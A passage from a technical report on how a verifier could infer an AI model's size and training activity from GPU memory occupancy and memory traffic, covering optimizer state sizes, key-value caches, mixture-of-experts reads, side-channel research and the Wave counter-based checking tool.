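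One way to save memory is to store the averages less precisely. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (2021) showed how to store each average in one byte instead of four, which cuts the two averages from 8 bytes to 2 and the standard total from 16 to 10. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the method spaces those values unevenly, divides the averages into small blocks and scales each block separately. An unusually large number then reduces precision only within its own block.

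*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) went further, reducing Adam from 16 bytes per parameter to 7. It uses 8-bit averages and also shrinks the stored parameters. The 16-bit working copy is a rounded version of the 32-bit copy, so *FlashOptim* keeps only the 16-bit copy and adds one byte that records roughly where the original number lay before rounding. Together, the three bytes act like a 24-bit number. If the chip updates each parameter as soon as its gradient is ready, it can discard the gradient immediately, and the total falls to 5 bytes. Operators who split a step into several micro-batches can't make this last saving, because they have to add up the gradients from all of them before updating anything.

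They also measured the peak memory needed to fine-tune (further train) Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The peak was 175 GiB (188 GB) with standard Adam and 113 GiB (121 GB) with the compressed version, or about 23 and 15 bytes per parameter. Both are well above the nominal 16 and 7 bytes, mainly because of activations. A verifier who saw 15 bytes per parameter might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the operator was using standard Adam with hardly any memory for activations.

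Compression had no measurable effect on quality in these tests, but the language model trained from scratch had only 124 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence of what works at large scale. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek stored Adam's averages in 16 bits without noticeable loss, while keeping the gradients and the full-precision copy in 32 bits. With a 16-bit working copy, that comes to 14 bytes per parameter, which matches Nvidia's formula. But *M+Adam* (2026) counts 10 bytes for Adam with 16-bit averages, because it assumes 16-bit gradients and does not count a separate working copy.

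Another approach is to use an optimizer that stores less, such as Muon, which keeps only a running average of the gradient. Muon adjusts the averaged gradient for a whole matrix of parameters so that the update is about equally strong in every direction, which removes the need for Adam's second average. The remaining average is the same size as the parameter matrix (*Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction*, 2026) and is normally stored in 32 bits (*Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States*, 2025). If everything else stays the same, the total falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 12.

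This saving can change how an operator sets up a job. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters. Each chip could hold a full copy of the training state with Muon, but with Adam the state did not fit and had to be divided among the chips.

Developers now use Muon to train large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using it for most of the model and Adam for the rest, including the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes replacing Adam in those tables, for a later model, with another method that keeps one average, to save memory. It also lists two other large Chinese models, GLM 5 and Kimi-K3, that use a variant of Muon. A verifier who assumed Adam for a model like these would overestimate the memory the operator needed by about a third.

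Engineers can also compress Muon's average. *MuonQ* (2026) reports tests on a small version of GPT-2. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32 shrank the average from 324 MB to 81 MB. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose slightly, from 36.4 to 37.5. At 4 bits it jumped to 70, which would ruin the model. *MuonQ* proposes a more careful method of 4-bit storage to avoid this.

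Researchers are already testing even smaller formats for Adam. *Beyond Dense Adam States* (2026) describes earlier work that aimed for 2 to 4 bits per average. Ding and colleagues stored both of Adam's averages in a 4-bit format, which takes about 5 bits per number including scaling factors, and dropped the 32-bit copy of the parameters. If gradients take 2 bytes, the total is a little over 5 bytes per parameter. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 64 billion tokens, using these averages alongside a relative of Muon, but only simulated the 4-bit formats, on chips that don't support them. The model's final loss, or prediction error, was 0.84% higher than that of a 16-bit run. They measured actual memory savings separately, on four layers running on a single consumer GPU, where peak memory with Adam fell by about 40%.

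### Four-bit arithmetic and eighteen bytes

Training in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, which operators and chip makers increasingly advertise, usually doesn't cut memory use by half or three quarters. The chip converts numbers to 8 or 4 bits just before multiplying them, but most of what it stores from one step to the next stays at higher precision.

According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no large open model had used 8-bit training before DeepSeek-V3. Soon afterwards, Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a 4-bit format, and its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit run (*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, 2025).

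*Dory1.0-4B* used the same 4-bit format for about 4.5 trillion tokens, which made training about 20% faster. But the chips still stored 16-bit parameters, along with 32-bit gradients, 32-bit averages and a 32-bit copy of the parameters. Together these take 18 bytes per parameter, more than the standard account gives for 16-bit training. A verifier who assumed that 4-bit training needs half a byte per parameter would underestimate the memory by a factor of 36.

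In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker AMD also kept a full-precision copy of the parameters when they trained a 20-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit format. Their work shows why the copy is hard to do without. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so tiny changes in a full-precision parameter can flip its 4-bit version back and forth between two neighboring values. 4-bit training needed 20% more steps than 16-bit training to reach the same quality, or 5% more with a correction for this flipping.

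Some methods store the training state in fewer bits. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an 8-bit scheme that uses 2 bytes for the main copy of each parameter, 1 for the gradient, 1 for the first average and 2 for the second. The total is 6 bytes per parameter, not counting any separate working copy.

Low-precision training can also shrink activations, because the chip can store the inputs to its multiplications in the smaller format. DeepSeek stored many of these inputs in 8 bits when training DeepSeek-V3. But in Nvidia's breakdown for that model, this saved only about 16 GB of the 131 GB of activations per GPU, because the rest needed higher precision or did not qualify for other reasons.

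The table shows the memory needed for each parameter, excluding activations. The rows for 8-bit Adam and both versions of Muon combine the source's figure for the optimizer state with the standard figures for everything else. The row for 4-bit averages assumes 2-byte gradients.

| Training method | Working copy | Gradient | Extra precision | Optimizer state | Total bytes per parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
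| Adam with 32-bit gradients | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 | *Dory1.0-4B* |
| Adam, standard account | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Rajbhandari and colleagues |
| Adam with 16-bit averages and 32-bit gradients | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 14 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Muon with a 32-bit average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* |
| Adam with 8-bit averages | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* |
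| Muon with an 8-bit average | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 | *MuonQ* |
| Compressed Adam | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues |
| Compressed Adam, discarding gradients at once | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues |
| Adam with 4-bit averages | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 5.2 | Ding and colleagues |

A verifier can use these figures to estimate how large a model an operator could train in the 20 GB that the memory-filling test leaves free. The limit is 1.25 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter and 4 billion at 5 bytes. Activations would lower both numbers, while moving part of the training state off the chip would raise them. A verifier who wants to rule out training above a certain size should use 5 bytes, since a determined operator would choose the most compact method available. There is little evidence so far that such methods work for very large models, but relying on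 that would be risky because an operator might have better methods than the published ones.

Even 5 bytes is too high if the operator trains only part of a model. Gradients and optimizer state exist only for trained parameters, and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Suppose an operator freezes 70 billion parameters at 16 bits and adds 700 million trainable ones. The frozen parameters take up 140 GB and the trainable ones about 11 GB at 16 bytes each, for a total of 151 GB, or about 2.1 bytes per parameter. Storing the frozen parameters in 4 bits reduces the total to 46 GB, a third of what the same model needs for 16-bit inference. An occupancy reading could therefore help detect the training of a whole model but would be of little use for detecting this kind of fine-tuning.

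### What 1,120 GB could mean

Suppose a verifier adds up the live data on a group of chips and gets 1,120 GB. That matches the standard figure for training a model with 70 billion parameters, but several other uses could produce the same total.

| What the chips are doing | Parameters in the model | What fills the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Training with standard Adam | 70 billion | 16 bytes per parameter |
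| Training with compressed Adam | 160 billion | 7 bytes per parameter |
| Holding one model at 16 bits | 560 billion | 2 bytes per parameter |
| Holding one model at 4 bits | 2.24 trillion | Half a byte per parameter |
| Serving one model to many users | 70 billion | 140 GB of parameters and 980 GB of key-value cache |
| Running eight copies of one model | 70 billion | 140 GB for each copy |

The possible parameter counts differ by a factor of 32, and most of the explanations involve no training. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at the upper end of the range, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek distributes it with its experts in 4 bits and most of the rest in 8. Experts are the parts from which a mixture-of-experts model selects a few for each token, and they usually contain most of its parameters. At half a byte each, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 GB, so the released model should fit in 1,120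 GB with room for a cache. The base version is mostly in 8 bits and would not fit, because it would need about 1,600 GB.

A reliable parameter count would help most in choosing between these explanations. If the verifier establishes that the model has 70 billion parameters, it can rule out the single larger models. It can also rule out training with compressed Adam, unless activations fill the rest of the memory. Standard training, a large cache and eight copies would remain possible. If the verifier instead knows only that the chips are running inference and not training, it can rule out the training rows but still cannot tell 70 billion parameters from 2 trillion.

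The verifier could test the cache explanation against the operator's records of use. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a common arrangement in which each layer stores eight sets of keys and values for every token, each 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number, a model with 80 layers stores:

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 80 = 327,680 bytes per token

The first factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. At this rate, 980 GB holds about 3 million tokens, enough for 365 users with 8,192 tokens of text each, which would be a plausible load for a busy service. If the operator's records showed only 20 such users, the cache should take up about 54 GB, leaving 926 GB unexplained.

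This check depends on the model's design. DeepSeek reports that, for texts of a million tokens, V4 reduces the cache to about 2% of what the common arrangement needs. With a cache that small, 980 GB would hold around 150 texts of that length. The check also requires a figure for live data, since a service with hardly any users could still have reserved 980 GB.

Even if other evidence shows that the chips are training all of a model's parameters, the verifier needs to know the optimizer, the number formats and the amount of text in each micro-batch to estimate how many parameters there are. With standard Adam and 183 GB of activations, 1,120 GB corresponds to about 59 billion parameters. With the 5-byte method and almost no activations, it could correspond to as many as 224 billion. For a fixed number of training tokens, estimated training compute would vary by the same factor of nearly four,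 which could easily put a run on either side of a legal threshold.

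## How many bytes training and inference move

Occupancy can leave the number of parameters uncertain by a factor of four, even when the verifier knows that the chips are training a model. The verifier can also estimate model size from traffic, because a chip has to read a parameter from memory each time it uses it. Dividing the bytes read by the number of passes through the model, if that number is known, gives the approximate size of the parameters in bytes. This works well when a model is generating text, because most of the traffic then comes from reading parameters, but less well in training, where much of the traffic has other causes.

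### One pass through the model for every token

Each decode step adds one token to every user's text. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the chip has to read the whole model from HBM at each step. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time for a step on one chip as

step time = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the chip's memory bandwidth, b is the number of users it serves at once, and C is its speed in FLOP per second. The first term is the time needed to read the parameters, and the second is the time needed for the arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

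During inference, the chip reads each parameter once per step and uses it for every user's next token. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits therefore needs 140 GB of parameter reads per step, whether it serves one user or a hundred. The time spent on computation grows with the number of users. H100s can do about 990 trillion FLOP per second at this precision, so computation takes as long as the parameter reads at roughly 300 users, and memory is the bottleneck below that.

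Each step also reads every user's key-value cache, and this part does grow with the number of users. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *Token-as-a-Utility*, a proposal for billing AI services by the resources they use, give a formula for the bytes behind each token. For a whole step, it becomes

bytes per step = W + nkt

where W is the size of the parameters in bytes, n is the number of users, k is the cache size per token of text, and t is the average length of the users' texts. With the common cache arrangement of 327,680 bytes per token, a user with 8,192 tokens of text adds 2.7 GB to each step. Fifty-two such users add 140 GB. A verifier who attributed all of this traffic to a 16-bit model's parameters would estimate 140 billion of them, twice the true number.

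Aun and colleagues checked the formula by timing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on workstation GPUs. Across 18 test conditions, the time per step closely followed the predicted number of bytes, and the GPUs reached about 89% of their rated bandwidth.

*Measuring GPU Memory Traffic on the NVIDIA GB10 Without C2C Telemetry* (Panigrahy, Kota and colleagues, 2026) tested the prediction more directly by counting bytes. The GB10 is a chip for desktop AI computers. Its GPU has no memory of its own and shares ordinary LPDDR5X memory with the main processor, so any request that misses the GPU's L2 cache goes to that shared memory. The researchers found five L2 counters that a separate program can read every 10 ms while the chip works normally. When they moved known amounts of data, the counters were off by at most 0.28%. Reading the counters slowed a test job by no more than 0.53%, less than the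 ordinary variation between runs.

They then measured an unmodified vLLM server. The last column of the table divides the measured bytes by two, since both models use 16-bit parameters.

| Model and prompt | Predicted reads per token | Measured reads per token | Parameters implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, short prompt | 7.49 GiB | 7.52 GiB | 4.04 billion |
| Mistral 7B, short prompt | 13.25 GiB | 13.26 GiB | 7.12 billion |
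| Mistral 7B, prompt of 1,510 tokens | 13.45 GiB | 13.47 GiB | 7.23 billion |

Mistral 7B has about 7.25 billion parameters. The estimate from the short prompt is nearly 2% too low because the chip reads only a few rows of the table that converts tokens into numbers. The estimate from the long prompt is closer only because reads from the cache happen to make up for the rows that the chip skipped.

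These results are very good for a verifier, but they come from tests with one user at a time on a chip without HBM. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also send memory requests through an L2 cache, so a similar method should work on them, but Panigrahy and colleagues tested only the GB10.

### Why bytes per second are not enough

The estimates above depend on knowing how many tokens the server had generated. For Mistral 7B, a traffic counter alone shows only 226 GB/s. That could mean 14.5 GB read 15.5 times a second, as it did here, or a model half that size read 31 times a second. A chip decoding at full speed runs close to its memory bandwidth limit whatever the size of the model, so the byte rate depends mostly on the chip.

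A larger model can use a smaller share of the bandwidth. Mistral 7B used 83% of the GB10's rated bandwidth while decoding. In *The GPU Needs an Operating System*, Nourai and Bastani (2026) ran a 397-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs at the highest load that still met their response deadlines. Memory was active only about 26% of the time on average.

To turn a byte rate into a model size, the verifier needs to know how often steps begin. Faster sampling might not reveal this. Mistral 7B took about 65 ms per step, so the counter, sampled every 10 ms, gave six or seven readings per step. But the chip reads one layer after another and starts the next step almost immediately, so the running total of bytes probably rises at a nearly constant rate, with no obvious break between steps.

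A verifier can work out an upper limit on a model's size from the speed at which users receive text, without a memory counter. If a user gets 15.5 tokens a second and each step produces one token, the chip completes 15.5 steps a second. The GB10's rated bandwidth is 273 GB/s, so it can read at most 17.6 GB per step. This limits the model to 8.8 billion parameters at 16 bits, or 35 billion at 4 bits.

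Speculative decoding can produce several tokens in one step. A fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Nourai and Bastani's server guessed two tokens ahead, so one pass could produce up to three tokens. A verifier who counted three tokens from one pass as three steps would estimate a third of the true number of parameters, and the upper limit would be too low by the same factor.

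Dividing traffic by the total tokens generated for all users also gives the wrong answer, because each read of the parameters serves all users. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 2,048 tokens of text per user, Aun and colleagues calculated that the hardware time used per output token falls by a factor of 22.5 as the number of users rises from 1 to 70. In decode, most of that time is spent reading memory.

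Prefill further complicates long-run totals. When Mistral 7B processed a 1,510-token prompt, the GPU read 38.2 GiB and wrote 7.9 GiB in 0.4 seconds. The reads equal about 2.9 passes through the model, which is consistent with the server splitting the prompt into chunks. Panigrahy and colleagues attribute the writes mostly to the key-value cache and activations. Their figure of 128 KiB per token puts the cache at less than 0.2 GiB, so nearly all the writes must be activations.

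Prefill moved about 31 MiB per prompt token, while decode moved about 440 times as much per answer token. A data centre that summarizes long documents could therefore have much less traffic per token than one that writes long answers to short questions, even if both run the same model. To estimate N from an hour's total traffic, the verifier would need to know how many prefill and decode passes the chips had made.

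### What one training step moves

In training, the chip reads each parameter at least twice per micro-batch, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, where it uses the parameter to carry the error back to the previous layer. It also adds the new gradient to a running total for the step, which requires reading the old total and writing the new one. If each of these values takes two bytes, the traffic is at least 8 bytes per parameter per micro-batch.

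The update happens once at the end of the step. With the standard 16-byte version of Adam, the chip reads everything except the working copy of the parameters and writes everything except the gradient.

| Item | Bytes read | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Full-precision copy of the parameter | 4 | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 4 |
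| Working copy of the parameter | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 14 |

The update seems like a good way to measure N because it moves 28 bytes per parameter, regardless of the length of the text or the number of micro-batches. For 70 billion parameters, that is 1.96 TB. If 64 H100s with a combined bandwidth of 214 TB/s divide the update evenly, it takes at least 9 ms.

The rest of the step takes far longer. If a step covers 4 million tokens, the training formula gives

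6 × 70 billion × 4 million = 1.68 × 10^18 FLOP

At 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip, a realistic speed for an H100, the 64 chips take about 66 seconds. The update takes about 0.014% of that time. DCGM's default one-second average would rise by less than 0.01 during the update. A counter sampled every 10 ms could show it in one or two samples.

The share of time spent on the update doesn't depend on the size of the model. If T is the number of tokens in a step, F is the chip's actual arithmetic speed and B is its bandwidth, then

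update time / arithmetic time = (28N / B) / (6NT / F) = 28F / (6TB)

The ratio of update time to arithmetic time doesn't depend on N or the number of chips, and for a given type of chip, only T can vary much. In a fine-tuning job with 16,000 tokens per step, the update would take 3.5% as long as the arithmetic, and a verifier would have a much better chance of seeing it. A verifier who could isolate the update and knew the optimizer could still estimate N from the number of bytes moved. Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits cuts the traffic from 28 bytes per parameter to 16. Muon needs at least 20, plus whatever its extra matrix multiplications move.

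To see where the rest of the traffic comes from, suppose the 64 chips work in eight groups of eight. Each group holds all the parameters and handles one sequence of 8,192 tokens at a time. A step of 4 million tokens then contains about 488 sequences. As in the earlier 80-layer example, each sequence produces about 183 GB of activations, which the chips write in the forward pass and read in the backward pass.

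| Cause of traffic | Per sequence | Per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reading parameters in both passes | 280 GB | 137 TB |
| Adding up gradients | 280 GB | 137 TB |
| Writing activations and reading them back | 366 GB | 179 TB |
| Adam update | | 2 TB |
| Total | | 455 TB |

The update is less than half a percent of the total. Nearly all the rest depends on how the operator divides the work. If each group handled two sequences at a time, it would need half as many passes through the parameters and gradients, and the total would fall to about 318 TB with the same model and training data.

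These figures are minimums that count each necessary read and write once and ignore communication between chips. At full bandwidth, the 64 chips could move 455 TB in 2.1 seconds, while the step takes 66 seconds. Actual traffic can be much higher, because chips often read the same data several times during large matrix multiplications, as the example from Nvidia's developer forum suggests.

### An early law for training traffic

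Hestness and colleagues worked out a general formula for training traffic in 2019. In this report's notation, it is

bytes per training step ≈ λN + μb√N

The first term covers reading and updating the parameters. The second covers activations, which grow with the batch size b and the width of the network. The square root of N is a proxy for the width, because doubling a matrix's width and height quadruples its number of parameters. The constants λ and μ depend on the type of network and the length of its inputs.

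Hestness and colleagues fitted these constants to training runs on Nvidia GPUs, using a tool that counted each operation's input and output bytes.

| Type of network | λ | μ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model predicting words | 1,755 | 30,784 |
| Language model predicting characters | 3,510 | 102,980 |
| Translation | 533 | 22,653 |
| Speech recognition | 3,100 | 162,750 |
| Image classification | 66.7 | 268,862 |

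The first four are recurrent networks, which developers of language models have since largely replaced with transformers. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, reusing the same parameters for each item. The character network did this for 150 items and the speech network for 300, which helps explain their high values of λ. The image network was convolutional and didn't reuse its parameters in this way.

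Either term can be the larger one. For a word-predicting model with 23.8 billion parameters and a batch of 128, the formula gives 41.8 TB for the first term and 0.6 TB for the second, so traffic is almost proportional to N. For an image network with 732 million parameters and a batch of 32, it gives 0.05 TB for the first term and 0.23 TB for the second. Most of that traffic comes from activations, so a verifier would learn little about N from the total.

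A transformer trained today fits the same general form, but the constants are less useful because the operator can change λ without changing the model. By the count in the previous section, λ is 8 bytes for each micro-batch plus 28 for the update, which comes to 36 bytes with one micro-batch per step and about 3,900 with 488.

The square-root formula can also underestimate how much activation traffic grows. Doubling both the number of layers and the hidden dimension of a transformer quadruples the activations for each token, because there are twice as many layers and each one is twice as wide. The same change makes N about eight times as large, so the formula gives an increase of only 2.8 times.

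The formula also ignores the cache, counting only what each operation needs. Hestness and colleagues added the extra reads that large matrix multiplications cause when their inputs don't fit in the cache. For a large word-predicting model, this lowered the predicted use of the chip's arithmetic capacity from 80% to 46%. It also reduced the largest prediction error on the hardware they tested from 42% to 15%.

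Modern software often cuts traffic by combining operations, a technique called kernel fusion. For example, the first line of the Adam update is m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g. If one kernel multiplies m by β₁ and another adds the gradient term, the chip reads and writes m twice, moving 16 bytes per parameter. A fused kernel does both calculations while m is on the processor and moves only 8. The 28-byte figure for the whole update applies only if the software fuses all of the update's operations.

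FlashAttention applies the same idea to attention and has a much larger effect. In the 80-layer model above, with 64 attention heads, a sequence of 8,192 tokens produces 4.3 billion attention scores in each layer, or 8.6 GB at two bytes per score. Without fusion, the chip writes the scores to HBM, reads them to convert them into proportions, writes the proportions, and reads those to combine the values. Over 80 layers, these transfers total 2.7 TB in the forward pass alone, about 20 times the size of the parameters. Over a whole step, this traffic would add about 1,340 TB and nearly quadruple the total. FlashAttention keeps the scores on the processor, so almost none of this traffic reaches HBM.

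One operator could therefore generate several times as much traffic as another while training the same model on the same data. To predict training traffic, a verifier would need to know which software the operator used as well as the design of the model.

### Active and total parameters

A chip running a mixture-of-experts model for one user reads only the selected experts and the parts of the model that every token uses, so its decode traffic scales with the number of active parameters. When it serves several users at once, their tokens select different experts, and the chip has to read every expert that at least one token selects.

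Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, give the expected number of experts that a batch uses in each layer:

experts read = E(1 − (1 − k/E)^b)

E is the number of experts in the layer, k is the number selected for each token, and b is the number of tokens. The chance that a given token uses a given expert is k/E, so the chance that no token uses it is (1 − k/E)^b. The formula assumes that every expert is equally likely to be selected and that selections for different tokens are independent. Qwen3 selects 8 of 128 experts for each token, so 16 tokens use about 82 different experts.

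The table applies the formula to Qwen3, Kimi K2 (a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters), and gpt-oss-20b (a smaller open model from OpenAI).

| Model | Experts selected per token | 1 user | 16 users | 64 users | 256 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Qwen3 | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 64% | 98% | over 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 8 of 384 | 2.1% | 29% | 74% | over 99% |

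Measurements also show that larger batches read more of the model per step. Aun and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b read 4.1 GB of parameters per step for one user and 13.2 GB, roughly the size of the whole model, for 64 users. A curve based on the formula matched their measurements to within 19%. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62% of all experts and batches of 64 used 95%.

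Memory traffic measured on a lightly used server could make a model look much smaller than it is. DeepSeek-V3's main model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so traffic for a single user would suggest a model about one eighteenth of its true size. With hundreds of users, the traffic would be close to that of a dense model with 671 billion parameters.

A verifier can use the active parameter count to estimate training compute and the total parameter count to estimate memory use. If an operator let a verifier send its own requests to a server with no other users, the verifier could estimate the active count by sending one request at a time and the total count by sending several hundred at once. It would have to subtract key-value cache traffic, which also grows with the number of requests.

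When training a mixture-of-experts model, a micro-batch usually contains thousands of tokens, so almost every expert receives at least one. Parameter traffic therefore scales with the total number of parameters, although the arithmetic scales with the number active per token. The same is true of prefill with long prompts.

Speculative decoding raises the number of experts read even for a single user, because the model processes several possible tokens in one pass. *The Limits of Speculation* (2026) reports a median of 12.1 different experts per layer when a pass covered two tokens, and 22.6 when it covered six.

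Engineers are also finding ways to speed up decoding by reading fewer experts. Oncescu and colleagues keep each token's most important experts and choose the rest from those the chip has to read anyway for other users. With 16 users, this cut the time spent on the expert layers by 39% in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and by 15% in one with 235 billion. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

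*Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data* (2026) describes a method that reads only part of each selected expert. For one user, it cut expert traffic to 18.3% of normal, close to the predicted 17.8% to 17.9%. Measured traffic stayed within half a percentage point of the prediction for batches of up to eight. A verifier who knows exactly how the software works can therefore predict traffic very accurately, but one who assumes ordinary decoding could be wrong by a factor of more than five for the experts, which hold most of the model's parameters.

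### Recovering a model's size from its reads

Security researchers used memory traffic to learn about models well before regulators took an interest, because they worried that a rival could steal a confidential design by watching the hardware. In 2018, Weizhe Hua and colleagues showed that someone observing an accelerator's memory accesses could infer the structure of an image-recognition network even if the data was encrypted. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys this kind of attack and others that use power consumption, timing or radio emissions.

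Early attacks used memory addresses as well as the amount of data. A layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it, so an attacker can find the boundary between them by seeing when the chip starts reading addresses it has just written. Ordinary GPU counters don't give a verifier this information. *reverse engineering the memory layout of gpu inference* notes that Nvidia's interface for performance counters gives the total number of loads but not their addresses.

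Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, tried to recover a network's structure without using memory addresses. They built a small accelerator with a counter for the number of bytes read, sampled it 250,000 times a second and ran six image-recognition networks. Different layers produced different patterns of bursts. One program used these patterns to find 73.9% of the boundaries between layers. A second program, given the correct boundaries, identified the type of layer with 95.3% accuracy.

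The first program also reported many false boundaries. In ResNet-50, the deepest of the networks, only a third of the boundaries it reported were real. Identical neighboring layers were hard to tell apart, which would be a problem in language models, where most layers have the same shape. The sampling was also far faster than a verifier could expect from current tools. DCGM's shortest sampling period is a tenth of a second, which is 25,000 times as long as the period used in the experiment.

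Banerjee and colleagues also tested a defense that kept memory traffic constant by adding fake reads and delaying real ones. With this defense, fewer than one in 10,000 of the boundaries the program reported were real, and the networks ran 14.6% slower on average. An operator might want such a defense to protect its designs from other customers, but the defense would also hide them from a verifier.

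*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ASPLOS conference in March, uses this kind of attack for oversight. It checks claims about a model's size using performance counters, without looking at the model's parameters or the users' data.

The counts come from Nsight Compute, which measures each kernel separately. This avoids the problem of finding where steps begin, because the verifier can look at one known operation at a time. Part of Wave's evaluation compares the bytes loaded with the theoretical amount for the multiplication that produces the queries, keys and values used in attention. In a GPT-2-style layer with hidden dimension h, this multiplication uses 3h² parameters, or 6h² bytes at 16 bits. If a counter shows about 101 MB, then h is about 4,096. If the same operation appears 32 times in one pass, the model probably has 32 layers, and the approximate formula for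 a transformer gives

12 × 32 × 4,096² ≈ 6.4 billion parameters

This is a much stronger basis for an estimate than a whole-chip total, because the verifier can check the width and number of layers separately. But the calculation depends on the model's design. Many newer models have fewer keys and values than queries, so the same number of bytes would imply a larger h.

The project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes tests with various sizes of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models on three Nvidia GPUs, the H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 5080. Only the H100 tests involved HBM, because the other two are consumer cards with another type of memory. Each test generated one token in prefill and one in decode, and used the decode step for the check.

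Wave checks an operator's claim by searching for a model that would contradict it and still match the counter readings. Suppose a cloud company says it is running a model of at least a certain size, but a customer suspects it has switched to a smaller, cheaper one. Wave searches for a model below that size that could have produced the readings. If it finds one, the readings don't support the claim.

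To check a claimed maximum size, which is closer to what a regulator would want to enforce, Wave searches for a model larger than the limit. Xu and colleagues tested each kind of claim with stated sizes of 0.75 and 1.25 times the true size.

| Claim being tested | Stated size compared with true size | Claim is | Error if Wave gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | 0.75 times | True | False alarm |
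| Minimum size | 1.25 times | False | Missed violation |
| Maximum size | 0.75 times | False | Missed violation |
| Maximum size | 1.25 times | True | False alarm |

The tests of maximum size covered an operator splitting a model's large matrix multiplications into several small ones to make the model look smaller. Of the 14 cases, one had no splitting, three split every layer, and ten split between one and five layers at random. All used a hidden dimension of 1,024, compared with 8,192 in a typical 70-billion-parameter model. At this size, the largest matrix in a layer takes about 8 MB at 16 bits and fits easily in an H100's cache, so an HBM counter could miss repeated reads of it.

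The code page describes the procedures for these tests but not how often Wave was wrong or how much it slowed the model down. Xu and colleagues measured the slowdown by comparing normal runs with runs that collected one timing figure and runs that collected everything Wave needs. Because the margins were 25%, the tests also don't show whether Wave would detect a model 10% over a limit. A 25% margin may be precise enough for a regulator, since most other uncertainties in estimating N are much larger.

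All of Wave's tests involve inference. The forward pass in training also includes the multiplication for queries, keys and values, so one could in principle infer h and the number of layers the same way. The backward pass adds two more multiplications for each one in the forward pass, and activation recomputation can make some operations run twice. A training version of Wave would have to recognize these extra operations, or it could count the same layer several times and overestimate the model's size.

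## How splitting a model across chips changes the readings

Training a 70-billion-parameter model with standard Adam takes 1,120 GB of memory before activations, so the operator has to divide the work among at least 14 H100s and often uses hundreds or thousands. Some arrangements give each chip a different part of the model, while others give many chips the same part so that they can process more text at once. A memory counter records only the bytes on its own chip, so its reading doesn't show whether other chips hold different parts or copies of the same one. To estimate N, a verifier therefore has to find out how the operator divided the work.

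### What each chip holds

In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and its training state, processes its own share of the text, and averages its gradients with those of the other chips. Every copy then gets the same update, so the copies stay identical. This shortens training but doesn't reduce the memory each chip needs for the model and its training state.

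Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) to remove these duplicates in three stages. In stage 1, each chip keeps only its share of the optimizer state and of the full-precision parameters. It updates that share of the model and sends the result to the other chips. In stage 2, each chip also keeps only its share of the gradients. In stage 3, each chip also keeps only its share of the 16-bit working parameters, and collects the rest from other chips when it needs them. Fully sharded data parallelism is PyTorch's version of stage 3.

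Other methods divide the calculation itself. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across a group of chips, so each chip calculates part of every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a series of whole layers, called a stage, and passes activations from one stage to the next. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. Each chip usually also keeps a copy of the parts that every token uses, such as attention.

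The table gives the memory each chip needs for training state, at the standard 16 bytes per parameter. R is the number of chips that would each hold a full copy under plain data parallelism. The letters t, p and e are the numbers of chips that share the model under tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism. X is the number of parameters in experts, and S is the number in the rest of the model.

| Method | What one chip holds | Bytes per chip |
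|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Everything | 16N |
| ZeRO stage 1 | All working parameters and gradients, and a share of the rest | 4N + 12N/R |
| ZeRO stage 2 | All working parameters, and a share of the rest | 2N + 14N/R |
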